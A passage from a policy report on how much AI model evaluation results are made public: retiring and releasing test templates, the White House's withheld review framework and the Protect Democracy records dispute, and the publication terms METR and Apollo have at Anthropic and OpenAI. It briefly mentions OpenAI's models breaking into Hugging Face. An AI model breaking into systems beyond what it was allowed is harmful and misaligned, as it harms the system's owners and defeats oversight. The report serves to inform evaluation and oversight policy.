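A reasonable compromise is to publish letters after the operator stops using them. The operator could replace a third of its templates each year and release the old ones once every known user of the affected products has installed a fix. Researchers could then check how the operator scored them, while the current templates stayed private. Some of the retired letters will still work on other products, so the operator should try them on every product in the sandbox before releasing them.

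### The dispute over federal secrecy

Classification is harder to work around, because sharing a classified result with someone who lacks clearance can be a crime, and a benefits agency might have no cleared staff. There are good reasons to classify some results, such as a table showing which models can break into which kinds of system, which would help an attacker choose a tool. An agency buying a product could manage with an unclassified version listing the model, its general weakness and the permissions to avoid granting it.

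*White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from The Standing, a small news tracker, says that officials including Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments until the executive order was in place. CAISI had published more than 40. The account is consistent with later reports that CAISI had stopped publishing. If it is right, agencies have lost a free source of comparisons.

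On 1 September, Protect Democracy, a non-partisan non-profit, sued four federal bodies for records about the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. In its complaint, the group says it wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal authority, but not the classified benchmarks or the threshold at which a model comes under the framework. It argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that excluded companies can't know why they were left out.

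In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy notes that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company and independent evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. People working on remedies still couldn't tell whether the government's framework tested for the same failure. The group agrees that the most advanced models need rigorous testing, but objects to the limits on who may see the rules.

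The government refused on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises its letter, which withholds 30 records totalling 60 pages in full and says that no part can reasonably be separated and released. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides had struck an agreement in September. The main items and reasons were:

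| Record | Length | Government's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; the 2015 information-sharing law; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential customer lists |

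The government has a fairly strong case for withholding the partners' names, because companies supplied their customer lists in confidence and thieves could use the names to find out who has early access to a powerful model. Its case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. In August an unnamed official indicated that the framework wasn't classified but that the White House still didn't intend to publish it. In October the government cited the exemption for classified information and warned of "grave damage to national security". It may have classified the document in between, or parts of it may have been classified all along. No court appeared to have ruled on the government's reasons by early November.

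The 2015 law encourages companies to report flaws by keeping what they share out of public records, but the government now also relies on it to withhold the programme's rules. An operator that promises vendors confidentiality under the same law should therefore decide beforehand which results it will publish anyway.

#### Independent assessors

One proposed remedy would keep the information secret but let someone outside the deciding agencies check their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the NSA makes a mistake, nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch it.

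The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and they don't depend on funding from the developers whose models they would examine. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as in FedRAMP. NIST would also publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The paper says the extra step would take time and money, but describes this as manageable because the centres already work under government contracts.

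This would give the NSA a technical second opinion. It would add less independence from government, because the Pentagon sponsors or pays several of the centres it would appoint. The public and a benefits agency would learn nothing unless the assessors could publish at least a summary. The published criteria for trusted partners would address more of Protect Democracy's complaint, because an excluded company could at least see which criteria it didn't meet.

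### What outside evaluators may publish

AI companies face the same conflict when they let outsiders examine unreleased models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them report the evidence and conclusions they can share. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

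The terms that METR has at Anthropic and those that Apollo has at OpenAI are the easiest to compare:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Broadly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves staff in advance; Apollo can ask for others |
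| Publication | Anthropic can't block it | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining redactions | METR can describe them and say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

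CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR can publish without prior approval, but METR's terms are the best that Anthropic offers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, drawing on a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. So a reader told only that "an independent evaluator" examined an Anthropic model doesn't know whether the company could have blocked an unfavorable report.

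Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction may prevent a misunderstood remark from becoming a published finding, but an employee's warning about a problem that left no written trace might never reach the public.

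Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement. This right protects readers because, if OpenAI removed the evidence for a conclusion, they would at least know that something was missing and how much it mattered.

The other three agreements are with Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will carry out two assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will publish its findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

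Critics think OpenAI has retreated from the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that evaluators find their blind spots by talking to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

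Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that an assessment isn't independent if the company decides much of what the assessors investigate. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection about scope is sound, because evaluators who are free to publish everything they find still can't report on relevant records they never saw. thezvi's view seems fairer overall, which is that the assessors are credible and the work is worth doing, but the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

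A sandbox operator could take the better terms from both companies. Its contract with the vendor of the benefits assistant might include these:

- The vendor can ask for redactions only from a short, closed list of categories, and has ten working days to do so.
- Failure rates and the type of flaw are never on that list.
- The operator can say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed.
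- Agencies that use the product, or are about to buy it, can read the full version under a confidentiality agreement.
- The operator needs nobody's permission to warn an agency about a danger to claimants.

The published version should also mark every conclusion that depends on evidence the reader can't see. METR tried to do this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report. METR had read five passages that were missing from the report's public version. For the benefits assistant, one sentence might be enough, such as "We confirmed this from the vendor's filter logs, which we have agreed not to publish."
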